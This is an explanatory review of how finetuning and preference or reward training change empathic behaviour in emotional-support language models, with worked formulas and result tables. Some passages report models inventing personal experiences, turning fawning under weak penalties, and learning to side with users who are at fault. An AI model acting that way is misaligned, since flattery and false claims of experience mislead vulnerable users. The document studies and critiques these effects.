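Finetuning a model on example dialogues is called supervised finetuning because each example supplies the reply the model should learn to give. It makes the model's replies more like the examples, but people do not always find the new replies more empathic.

### From an example reply to a change in the weights

A training example consists of a dialogue history and the reply that a supporter gave to it. The model doesn't write a whole reply and then compare it with the example. It predicts the example one word at a time, and at each step it sees the example's earlier words, not its own guesses. Making the example reply more probable is the same as lowering the loss

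L = −Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a seeker has failed a driving test and the example reply begins "What happened?" For the first word, the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.70, "That" 0.20, "What" 0.05 and all other words combined 0.05. The loss for this word is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of "What" in proportion to 0.95 (1 minus its probability) and lower the scores of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so the score of "I'm" falls the most. A single example changes very little, but after thousands of similar examples, the model opens with a question more often.

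The finetuning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If the supporters asked a question in 30% of similar situations, the rate at which the model asks one moves towards 30%. Finetuning teaches the model how often the supporters did something as well as how they did it. It also gives careless and thoughtful replies the same weight.

Many recent studies leave the original weights fixed and train a small addition, a method called LoRA. It replaces a weight matrix W with

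W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. This makes it possible to finetune a model with several billion parameters on a single graphics card.

*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) used the same procedure to simulate a seeker, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the seekers' messages instead of the supporters'. The simulated seeker often did not follow the profile in its prompt, because a long dialogue history outweighed the profile. Evidently, it was easier to teach the model to write like seekers in general than like one particular seeker.

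Finetuning on example dialogues is older than instruction-tuned models. *CAiRE* (2019) finetuned a pretrained model on EmpatheticDialogues. The model simultaneously learned to write the listener's reply, predict the right response and detect the speaker's emotion. The developers also gave it a persona with sentences such as "i am a good friend of humans".

### Vicuna before and after

After Raamkumar and Loh finetuned Vicuna on a sample of EmpatheticDialogues, their GPT-3.5 judge detected all five behaviour types in a larger share of Vicuna's replies, with the largest increase in mirroring.

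| Measure | Vicuna as released | Vicuna finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with mirroring | 78.52% | 94.08% |
| Emotional reaction (0 to 2) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Interpretation (0 to 2) | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Distinct-1 (0 to 1) | 0.702 | 0.768 |

With finetuning, the share of replies without mirroring fell from 21.5% to 5.9%. The replies averaged 1.58 for interpretation, so at least 58% of them contained a strong instance of it. The finetuned version also scored highest of all eight sources on exploration.

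However, the two columns may not describe the same model. In their list of models, Raamkumar and Loh call the untuned one "Vicuna FastChat-T5" and the finetuned one "Vicuna", but LMSYS released FastChat-T5 and Vicuna as two different models. According to LMSYS's *FastChat-T5 Model Card*, FastChat-T5 is a version of Google's Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters. LMSYS's *Vicuna* describes the original Vicuna as a finetuned version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* gives Llama 2 as the base of a later version. Both FastChat-T5 and Vicuna were trained on conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT.

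Raamkumar and Loh's published description doesn't make clear which model they finetuned. If it was the LLaMA-based Vicuna, their before-and-after comparison also includes a switch to a different and probably larger model. But "Vicuna" could equally be an abbreviation of the original model's name, since they describe the finetuned model as a version of the original. They had at least worked with FastChat-T5 before, in an earlier study that called it "VicunaT5".

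Later studies avoided this ambiguity. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) finetuned the same Llama 3 model on three counselling datasets, so that any differences in the results would come from the data. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) finetuned each of two models twice, once on replies with weak emotional reactions and once on replies with strong ones, which isolates the effect of how expressive the examples are.

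### Why would weaker examples raise a model's scores?

Another reason to doubt the Vicuna result is that the model's score for emotional reactions rose after finetuning, even though the examples came from crowdworkers, whose replies scored lower than the untuned model's. In the earlier study by Loh and Raamkumar, 14.0% of the crowdworkers' replies contained an emotional reaction, compared with 68.2% of FastChat-T5's. A model that learns to match the frequencies in such examples should express less emotion after finetuning.

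Raamkumar and Loh recommend selecting highly empathic dialogues for finetuning, but they describe their own data only as "a sample set" and don't give its size or say how they chose it. The sample might therefore have been better than the dataset as a whole.

The finetuning might also have taught the model the task without changing its style much. A general chat model may answer a personal story with information, and a few hundred examples could be enough to teach it to respond to the feeling instead. The model would then express sympathy in its own way, not the crowdworkers'. The BLEU scores fit this account, since Vicuna scored at most half as high as the dedicated systems even after finetuning.

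The replies' Distinct-1 score rose after finetuning, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model kept its own sympathetic sentences and added the crowdworkers' habits to them. Doing so could raise its scores above both sources, but it would also tend to make replies longer and so lower their Distinct-1 score.

A change of base model would explain the gains without any of these assumptions, so the rise in mirroring is weak evidence about the effects of finetuning on EmpatheticDialogues. The low BLEU scores suggest that the model learned few of the crowdworkers' habits.

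### SoulChat and two million rewritten samples

The evidence is clearer when the base model is known and the examples are more empathic than its own replies. Chen, Xing and colleagues built *SoulChat* (2023) in response to a complaint that ChatGPT tended to answer Chinese users with an apology, a definition of their problem and a list of suggestions. They wanted a model that first listened, asked questions and offered comfort.

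Real counselling transcripts are private, so they made their own data in three steps:

1. They obtained 215,813 questions on 12 topics, such as family, work and relationships, and 619,725 long answers from crowdworkers.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each exchange as a conversation with several turns. The prompt required the counsellor's replies to show empathy through listening, comfort, recognition, trust and emotional support.
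3. People checked the results and removed 105,134 samples, which left 2,300,248.

Each sample pairs a conversation so far with the next reply, so there are fewer separate conversations than samples. The researchers then finetuned ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese and English model with 6.2 billion parameters, for 30,000 steps of 80 samples. This was about one pass through the data and took 79 hours on eight graphics processors.

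Three raters with a background in psychology scored replies from 0 to 2. They rated replies to 100 dialogues from each of two test sets, one from SoulChat's own data and the other from SMILECHAT, an earlier dataset. MeChat is an earlier Chinese model for mental health support.

| Model | Empathy, own data | Helpfulness, own data | Empathy, SMILECHAT | Helpfulness, SMILECHAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
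| ChatGLM-6B (untuned) | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.84 |
| SoulChat | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| MeChat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| ChatGPT | 1.62 | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.97 |

Finetuning raised empathy on both sets. Unlike Vicuna's replies, SoulChat's also became clearly more similar to the examples. Their BLEU score for single words rose from 22.7 to 33.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. However, SMILECHAT is not a very different test, because ChatGPT also wrote its conversations by expanding single exchanges.

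SoulChat scored higher for empathy than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had written the training conversations. This is probably because ChatGPT had instructions to be empathic in every reply when it rewrote the data, and finetuning made that behaviour SoulChat's default.

Chen and colleagues see a conflict between empathy and helpfulness, because general advice seems helpful but not very empathic. Their results support this only slightly. SoulChat scored 0.05 points lower than its base model for helpfulness on one set and 0.01 higher on the other, and the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.47 for empathy). ChatGPT did score higher for helpfulness and lower for empathy than SoulChat on both sets. The study didn't count behaviours, so it doesn't show whether SoulChat asked more questions, which was one of the aims of the finetuning.

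The dialogues left out of the finetuning data also affect what a model learns. The researchers removed samples that mentioned suicide from SoulChat's data for safety and privacy, so the model had no examples of how to respond to a suicidal seeker. All four models got a perfect safety score, but the test dialogues from SoulChat's data had gone through the same filter, so the score is weak evidence of how the models would respond in an emergency.

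Two later Chinese projects used material closer to professional practice. *CPsyCoun* (2024) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on dialogues reconstructed from counselling reports, and concluded that the model had learned counsellors' techniques and conversational style. *PsyDT* (2024) aimed to copy a single counsellor. The researchers paid about $2,000 for 12 text sessions of 50 minutes, each on a different topic, between one qualified counsellor and volunteers. They used these sessions to generate synthetic conversations in that counsellor's style, based on 5,000 dialogues from SoulChat's data. A model trained this way will probably reproduce the counsellor's weaknesses as well as strengths.

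### Learning from a larger model

In SoulChat, a larger model rewrote human answers for a smaller one to imitate. Training a small model on a large model's output is called distillation. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing it. The researchers started from Welivita and Pu's 2,000 conversations, which came with rated replies from crowdworkers and four models. For supervised finetuning, they kept the cases where both the human and the model reply had been rated good.

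GPT-4o then improved either the human replies or a model's first drafts. A basic prompt asked only for higher empathic quality. Six other prompts targeted particular kinds of empathy: cognitive, affective or compassionate alone, all three together, all three in sequence, or whichever the reply lacked most. The improved replies served as finetuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the finetuned model's replies were more empathic than the untuned model's. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the seven prompts after supervised finetuning alone.

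| Finetuned model | Judge | Examples based on human replies (%) | Examples based on model drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 56.4–75.2 | 62.4–79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 67.2–91.6 | 89.2–98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini | 90.0–96.4 | 93.2–98.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini | 81.2–96.8 | 97.6–98.8 |

Examples based on model drafts did better in 25 of the 28 comparisons with the same prompt, student and judge. One would expect this if the students copy their examples, since readers had already rated the models' replies above the crowdworkers'. More data did not always help. Supervised finetuning on the combined replies of all four original models gave worse results than finetuning on the replies of some of those models alone.

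The size of the gains is much less certain than their direction. With the basic prompt and human replies, the finetuned Llama won 56.4% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 90.0% when Gemini was. No people rated the new replies, which Xie and colleagues list as a limitation. Win rates also don't show which behaviours changed.

Examples rated as good can still contain bad habits. When one speaker described tacos falling through the bottom of a bag, Mixtral, one of the four models, replied, "I've been there too," and a human rater scored the reply as good. A model finetuned on such replies will claim experiences it never had.

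### Do small models reach a ceiling?

*The Pursuit of Empathy* tested even smaller models on messages from people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and had people rate the results. The researchers used language models to create 10,000 short dialogues, 20 for each of 500 invented clients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the example replies, which were meant to recognise the emotion, treat the distress as normal and offer support. A clinical psychologist reviewed the material.

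Eight models with roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters were finetuned on 6,000 of these dialogues. Then 116 people rated replies to six client messages on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies came from each model before and after finetuning, and from Claude. The table shows how many of the eight models were rated higher on average before finetuning and how many were rated higher after.

| Client's message | Higher before | Higher after |
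|---|---|---|
| A panic attack in a grocery store | 5 | 3 |
| Anger at a woman for "leaving me alone" | 4 | 4 |
| Depression, barely able to get out of bed | 3 | 5 |
| Feeling as if the abuse is happening again | 7 | 1 |
| Fear of the noise from a roommates' party | 3 | 5 |
| Thoughts of drinking to numb everything | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 22 |

A split of 26 to 22 could easily occur by chance if finetuning made no difference, but the abstract says that finetuning generally improves perceived empathy. The discussion cites the panic attack as an example of a message where finetuning helped more, yet most models got higher ratings on that message without finetuning.

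After finetuning, all eight models' replies became slightly closer in meaning to Claude's, with similarity scores rising by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical. The training may have been too light to change what readers noticed. The researchers suggest another reason, that small models may learn to overuse affirming phrases. They also found more than ten suggestions to join a support group in the rated replies, from models with and without finetuning.

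Claude's replies got higher ratings than the small models' in 72 of 96 comparisons. The researchers take this as a sign of a possible "empathy ceiling" for models of this size. But if there were a ceiling, improvement should stop at some level despite more or better training, and the study tried only one amount of training. Size also made no visible difference among the small models. The four with up to 1.5 billion parameters improved in 11 of 24 cases, and so did the four larger ones.

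Some of the gap between the small models and Claude probably comes from faulty output rather than less empathy. Many of the small models' replies broke off mid-sentence, and others began with stray words that look like formatting faults, as in "Humanning the past is tough" and "African drums can be very triggering". Raters would have marked such replies down however well the model had understood the client. Several small models scored higher than Claude on particular messages. The finetuned Granite model, with about 3 billion parameters, averaged 4.04 for the message about depression, compared with 3.92 for Claude.

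The study therefore shows that finetuning small models on a small set of synthetic dialogues can fail to improve them, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can learn. Expert raters found that SoulChat, which has 6.2 billion parameters, improved after finetuning, but it was trained on nearly 400 times as many examples.

### Training a model to choose the strategy

Finetuning can also change when a model uses a behaviour. Kang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B as a strategy planner, which reads the conversation and picks one of the eight support strategies from the ESConv dataset. Another model then writes a reply that uses that strategy.

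With the planner, ChatGPT's preference bias (how strongly it favours some strategies over others) fell from 1.38 to 0.36, and its F1 score for matching the human supporter's strategy rose from 13.5 to 21.1 out of 100. Raters expected the new replies to satisfy the seeker more than ChatGPT's ordinary replies in 61.1% of comparisons, and less in 25.0%. The share of replies with a failing score fell from 16.7% to 8.0%.

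ChatGPT itself did not change. Llama 2 70B had exactly the same bias and F1 score when it used the planner, because the planner chose the strategy for both models. The planner had low bias because Kang and colleagues included each strategy equally often in its training data. A model that learns to match those frequencies is unlikely to favour reassurance. By contrast, the planners that Huang and colleagues trained on simulated conversations made GPT-4.1 more biased.

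Choosing a strategy doesn't require a large language model. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, reached nearly the same F1 score as a planner (21.0), although its bias was higher (0.60). An F1 score of 21 is low, but the test is strict because the prediction has to match one supporter's choice.

Kang and colleagues also finetuned Llama 2 7B to write the replies itself. Its bias fell from 0.77 to 0.36 and its F1 score rose from 13.7 to 21.5. BLEU-2, which also counts two-word sequences, rose from 5.0 to 7.2 with strategy labels in the training data and to 7.0 without them. The researchers call this a significant improvement in the quality of support. But BLEU measures only how similar the replies are to those of the ESConv supporters, who came last in the HEART benchmark.

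### Base models and instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model has already been through one round of finetuning before anyone trains it for empathy. Measuring the effect of that round would require comparing the same model before and after it. Kang and colleagues made a looser comparison, between the base version of Llama 2 70B and two other models that are instruction-tuned, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Llama chose questions far more often than the other two, and reassurance about half as often.

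Instruction tuning may therefore push models towards early reassurance, but Llama 2 and the OpenAI models are different models, and only Llama 2 was given example conversations (two of them). Examples alone can reduce the bias, as they did for ChatGPT. The study also included Tulu, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B, but the paper's discussion doesn't compare the two as the same model before and after tuning.

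The same issue affects the distillation results. Xie and colleagues list their student models as LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are the names of the base versions. If they used the base versions, some of the high win rates would come from teaching the models to hold a conversation at all, and a model that already chats well would gain less. This could help explain why the PTSD study found so little improvement, since at least some of its models were instruction-tuned.

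In 2026, papers often use supervised finetuning as a starting point or a baseline. *EmoLLM* (2026) uses it as a baseline for methods that reward a model for good replies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) first finetunes a model for five passes through dialogues distilled from more advanced models, then trains it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own replies. Using advanced models for distillation, evaluation and other steps cost about $800 in total.

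## How does training on preferences and rewards change the behaviours?

Supervised finetuning gives a model one reply to copy for each conversation, without showing which replies would be worse. Training on preferences or rewards compares several replies to the same message and makes the better ones more probable. The model can then write better replies than any example it has seen, but only by the criteria used to compare them.

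### From copying to comparing

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of replies, one better and one worse. For each pair, training lowers the loss

L = −ln σ(β ln R₊ − β ln R₋)

R₊ is the probability that the model now gives the better reply, divided by the probability before training. R₋ is the same ratio for the worse reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The loss can also fall when both replies become less probable, as long as the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

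Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses scores instead of pairs, and the replies come from the model itself:

1. The model writes several replies to the same conversation.
2. A judge, classifier or simulated seeker gives each reply a reward, r.
3. The method calculates each reply's advantage, A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation, within the group.
4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

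If four replies get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. To keep each step small, *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a support system that also looks up past dialogues, maximises the average of the usual clipped expression:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A)

Here ρ is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. With δ = 0.2, raising a good reply's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model.

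The method can score whole conversations as well as single replies, as *EmoLLM* does. Either way, it can only choose among the candidates the model produces. If they all offer reassurance and none asks a question, the model can't learn to ask questions.

### Better and worse strategies

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, used preference pairs to teach models which support strategy to choose. They found the pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a different way for the conversation to continue:

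1. A language model rates eight strategies from 1 to 10 for how well they suit the seeker's last message.
2. The search chooses a branch to explore, favouring those that have done well so far and those it has rarely tried.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes the supporter's reply and the seeker's answer, then continues for a few turns.
4. An LLM judge scores the supporter's replies for empathy, information, humanlikeness and strategy. The average updates the value of every branch that led there.

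The researchers kept complete conversations in which every reply had a high value, and paired those replies with low-value alternatives. They expanded 100 conversations from ExTES, a dataset written by a language model, into 423. Human raters preferred the high-value reply's strategy in 60.7% of pairs and the low-value reply's in 15.0%. For empathy, the split was 46.3% to 32.7%, so the pairs give a clearer training signal for strategy than for empathy.

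The table compares DPO on these pairs with supervised finetuning on the good replies alone, both using LoRA. F1 measures how well the model's strategies match those in the dataset. Bias is preference bias, and lower is better.

| Model | F1: untuned | F1: supervised | F1: DPO | Bias: untuned | Bias: supervised | Bias: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
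| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

DPO gave the highest F1 and the lowest bias for all three models. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, DPO again gave the highest F1, but Gemma's bias rose to 1.54. Human raters found the DPO replies more satisfying than the supervised ones in 62.3% of comparisons and less satisfying in 19.3%.

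Llama's bias of 2.65 after supervised finetuning is the maximum for eight strategies. A model reaches this maximum whenever it sometimes chooses one strategy in place of others but never chooses another in place of that one, so the score doesn't mean that Llama used only one strategy. Zhou and colleagues also found that supervised finetuning and ordinary GRPO each raised both accuracy and bias, so learning from rewards doesn't remove the bias by itself. They lowered it by including the model's uncertainty about each strategy in the reward.

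What a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies also depends on what is wrong with the worse ones. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a counsellor for clients who resist change. When the worse replies were confrontational, the trained model beat the original on attunement to the client in 61% of comparisons, but on persistence towards the goal in only 40%. When the worse replies gave in to the client, neither result differed clearly from 50%. With no training and a simple instruction to go along with the client's resistance, the model won 81% of comparisons on attunement, more than either trained version.

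### A reward from the supporter's and the seeker's side

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, argue that a reward based on one side of the conversation leads to poor replies. Scoring only the supporter's warmth encourages stock phrases, while scoring only the seeker's satisfaction encourages solutions without warmth. Their model first writes an analysis of the seeker's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

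- Resonation measures whether the analysis identifies the seeker's feelings, their causes and any unspoken needs.
- Expression measures whether the reply conveys this understanding in a warm and natural way.
- Reception measures whether the seeker would feel better after reading the reply.

The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three:

r = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

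Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.54, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.70. A warm, perceptive reply that would have little emotional effect on the seeker therefore loses much of its reward. GPT-4o-mini also acts as a bystander and scores the reply for clarity, accuracy and freedom from flattery. The method subtracts half the difference between a perfect bystander score and the actual one from the reward.

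One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues. It then tested the model on EQ-Bench3, in which an LLM judge scores responses to difficult social situations from 0 to 100.

| Training | Overall score | Warmth (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 10.4 |
| Supervised, crowdworkers' replies | 38.2 | 5.4 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 | 11.2 |
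| General-purpose reward | 62.3 | 11.6 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 |
| PERM without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 |

Training the model to copy the crowdworkers hurt it far more than PERM helped. Without the bystander penalty, the model became warmer but worse at balancing emotional understanding with practical help. The researchers describe its replies as fawning when the penalty was weak or absent. PERM helped the weaker starting model more, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 53.8 to 63.3 and Qwen3-4B from 83.1 to 85.7.

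In a blind study with 68 people, participants judging replies on EmpatheticDialogues chose PERM's as more empathic than the untrained model's 62.5% of the time, and more empathic than those of a model trained with a general-purpose reward 50% of the time. On the harder EQ-Bench3 situations, they chose PERM's replies 68.8% and 66.7% of the time against the same two models, respectively.

Rewarding a model for discovering hidden feelings may lead it to assume feelings the user doesn't have. In one example, a mother wrote that her baby was asleep and the house was peaceful. The untrained model called this wonderful, while PERM's model called such moments "deeply peaceful and a little bittersweet". The researchers see this as deeper understanding, because the scenario called the quiet moment rare. But the mother had not mentioned any sadness or fatigue, and a reader who was simply content might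 find the reply presumptuous.

### Rewarding a simulated seeker's mood

PERM's training covers only a single reply. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the outcome of a whole conversation. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a seeker with a personality, a history, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimates how the seeker would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The score is a language model's estimate and can't be checked like the answer to a sum, although the researchers call the reward "verifiable".

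Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 500 scenarios. The best version wrote down its reasoning before each reply and was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. Training raised its average final emotion score in test conversations from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut the share that ended below 10 from 76% to 9%. A version that also reasoned before replying, but was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later variant of PPO that replaces the second model's estimate with a group average, reached 72.0. Versions trained without reasoning tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

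In the best version, the frequency of "deep empathy" rose more than eightfold and praise became more common, while advice stayed rare. However, the "deep empathy" category includes restating the problem, sharing experiences that support the seeker's view and telling stories about oneself. The increase could therefore include more agreement and more invented experiences, as well as more understanding.

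Training was less effective when the simulated seeker was stricter, accepting fewer of the model's approaches and revealing less. The version with reasoning reached only 66.4, and the one without fell from 61.7 to 19.8. The researchers suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from a seeker who is hard to please.

The share of seekers who want validation also affects what the model learns. In RLVER's scenarios, 24.6% of seekers privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the model isn't told which ones. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied this share from 0% to 50%, trained the same Qwen model with GRPO, and tested it on posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault or not. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share, the model cleared at-fault writers of blame 3 to 4 percentage points more often. When training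 included no validation-seekers, the rate stayed at the untrained model's level. The model had learned to side more readily with everyone, including people who didn't want validation.

Newer methods reward each turn separately. *MICA* (2026) represents a simulated seeker's unmet needs as a point with three coordinates: the need for understanding, for emotional validation and for help in moving forward. It rewards each reply by how much it reduces the point's distance from the origin, where all needs are met. If a reply moves the seeker from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2. Basing the reward on the remaining distance would penalise a good reply just because the conversation had begun badly.

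In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) also change the criteria at each turn. A separate model reads the conversation and writes a new scoring guide each time, so emotional validation might get the most weight at the start and practical help more weight later. They compared models trained this way with models trained using earlier methods, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the scores below. In a separate blind comparison, 15 people with psychology-related backgrounds chose the best of three replies.

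| Training | Simulated seeker's final mood | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA (simulated seeker's needs met) | Chosen by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 | – |
| PERM | 9.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 | – |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 24.6 |
| MICA (reproduced) | 79.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 23.9 |
| RLVER with adaptive guide | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 | 51.5 |

PERM kept its advantage on EQ-Bench3 in this independent test, but it barely improved the mood of simulated seekers in longer conversations. RLVER showed the opposite pattern. Each method mainly improved results in the kind of situation used in its training.

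People chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although MICA had scored far higher with simulated seekers. Human readers may therefore not notice a large gain in simulation. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. On EMPA, the adaptive method ranked first with all three judges, but it scored 95.8 with DeepSeek, 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model had supplied the training scores, which may have raised the method's score with the DeepSeek judge.

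The adaptive guide also changed which tactics the models used. MICA's model had relied heavily on paraphrasing, and with the new guide it asked more questions and offered more reappraisal, information and empowerment. RLVER's model used less paraphrasing and advice and more reappraisal, the tactic that the taggers count least reliably.

### Rewarding a change of tactics: MINT

None of these rewards directly discourages a model from using the same tactics in every message. Zhan and colleagues added a reward that does, in a method called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). MINT combines a quality score with a score for novelty, breadth, or both.

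The quality score, q, comes from PsychoCounsel, a model trained on over 36,000 pairs of counselling replies. It learned to give the better reply in each pair a higher score, using the formula

P(reply a is better than reply b) = σ(qₐ − q_b)

For the other two scores, taggers label each sentence of a new reply with the ten tactics. The share of tactic k is

Q(k) = (cₖ + 0.1) / (C + 1)

where cₖ is the number of sentences with that tactic and C is the total number of labels. P(k) is the same quantity for the previous supporter message. Adding 0.1 to each of the ten counts avoids division by zero. Novelty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares, capped at 5, and breadth is the entropy of the new reply's shares:

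D = Σ Q(k) × ln(Q(k)/P(k))

H = −Σ Q(k) × ln Q(k)

Suppose the previous message had two sentences of validation and two of advice. Each of these tactics has a share of 2.1/5 = 0.42, and each of the other eight has 0.1/5 = 0.02. If the new reply has two questions and two paraphrases instead, the two new tactics add 0.84 × ln 21 to D and the two dropped ones subtract 0.04 × ln 21, so D is 0.80 × ln 21, or about 2.44.

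| New reply | Novelty, D | Breadth, H |
|---|---|---|
| Two validation, two advice | 0 | 1.35 |
| Two validation, two questions | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Two questions, two paraphrases | 2.44 | 1.35 |
| One each of validation, advice, question and paraphrase | 0.77 | 1.80 |

The last two rows show that novelty and breadth can favour different replies. Novelty also takes only the previous message into account, so a model that alternated between replies combining validation with advice and replies combining questions with paraphrases would score 2.44 every time.

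During training, the model writes eight replies to each conversation. MINT rescales every score within the group so that the worst reply gets 0 and the best gets 1, adds the scores, and uses GRPO to update the model. For replies longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), it multiplies the total by 200 divided by the length. Zhan and colleagues write that variety earns credit only when the reply is supportive, but adding the scores doesn't guarantee this. Before any length penalty, the least supportive reply could get a total of 1 for novelty alone, the same total as the most supportive reply would get if it were the least novel.

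### What MINT changed

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the 322 support conversations from their study of repetition, then tested the models at 315 points in the 50 Lend an Ear conversations. An LLM judge scored the replies with the Lend an Ear rubric. Lower scores are better for unsolicited advice, self-oriented responding and stickiness (repeating tactics from one message to the next).

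Results for the 1.7B model:

| Training | Words | Validating | Encouraging elaboration | Showing understanding | Unsolicited advice | Self-oriented | Overall | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 3.76 | 1.55 | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.07 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 |
| Quality | 199 | 4.47 | 4.56 | 3.14 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 |
| Quality and varied wording | 168 | 4.27 | 4.78 | 2.89 | 1.53 | 1.10 | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.63 |
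| Quality and novelty | 171 | 4.52 | 4.84 | 3.10 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.51 |
| Quality and breadth | 241 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 8.57 | 0.86 |
| All three | 199 | 4.43 | 4.03 | 3.50 | 2.07 | 1.38 | 4.25 | 6.77 | 0.64 |

Results for the 4B model:

| Training | Words | Validating | Encouraging elaboration | Showing understanding | Unsolicited advice | Self-oriented | Overall | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
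|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 3.78 | 1.64 | 3.20 | 2.01 | 1.08 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Quality | 205 | 4.58 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and varied wording | 149 | 4.35 | 4.69 | 3.82 | 1.34 | 1.07 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 |
| Quality and novelty | 170 | 4.11 | 4.86 | 4.30 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth | 197 | 4.12 | 3.23 | 3.61 | 2.70 | 4.23 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |
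| All three | 183 | 4.31 | 3.92 | 3.74 | 1.91 | 2.54 | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.72 |

"Varied wording" is an existing method that encourages a model to keep more word choices open. It barely changed how much the smaller model repeated tactics, and it kept the larger model's repetition at the same level as before training.

Training on quality alone raised the overall score but also made both models more repetitive, probably again because they put more tactics into each reply. The 4B model used an average of 6.58 of the ten tactics per reply. At that rate, about 66% would recur by chance, and the measured figure was 67%.

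Adding novelty reduced stickiness in the 4B model to 0.42, well below its untrained level, while the 1.7B model only returned to its untrained level of 0.51. The judge's rating of the 4B model for unsolicited advice fell from 2.01 without training to 1.11, close to the minimum of 1. The model's rating for encouraging elaboration rose from 1.64 to 4.86.

Most of the overall improvement came from training on quality alone, which had already raised elaboration to 4.85. Adding the novelty score mainly made the 4B model give less advice and repeat itself less, while its validation rating fell from 4.58 to 4.11.

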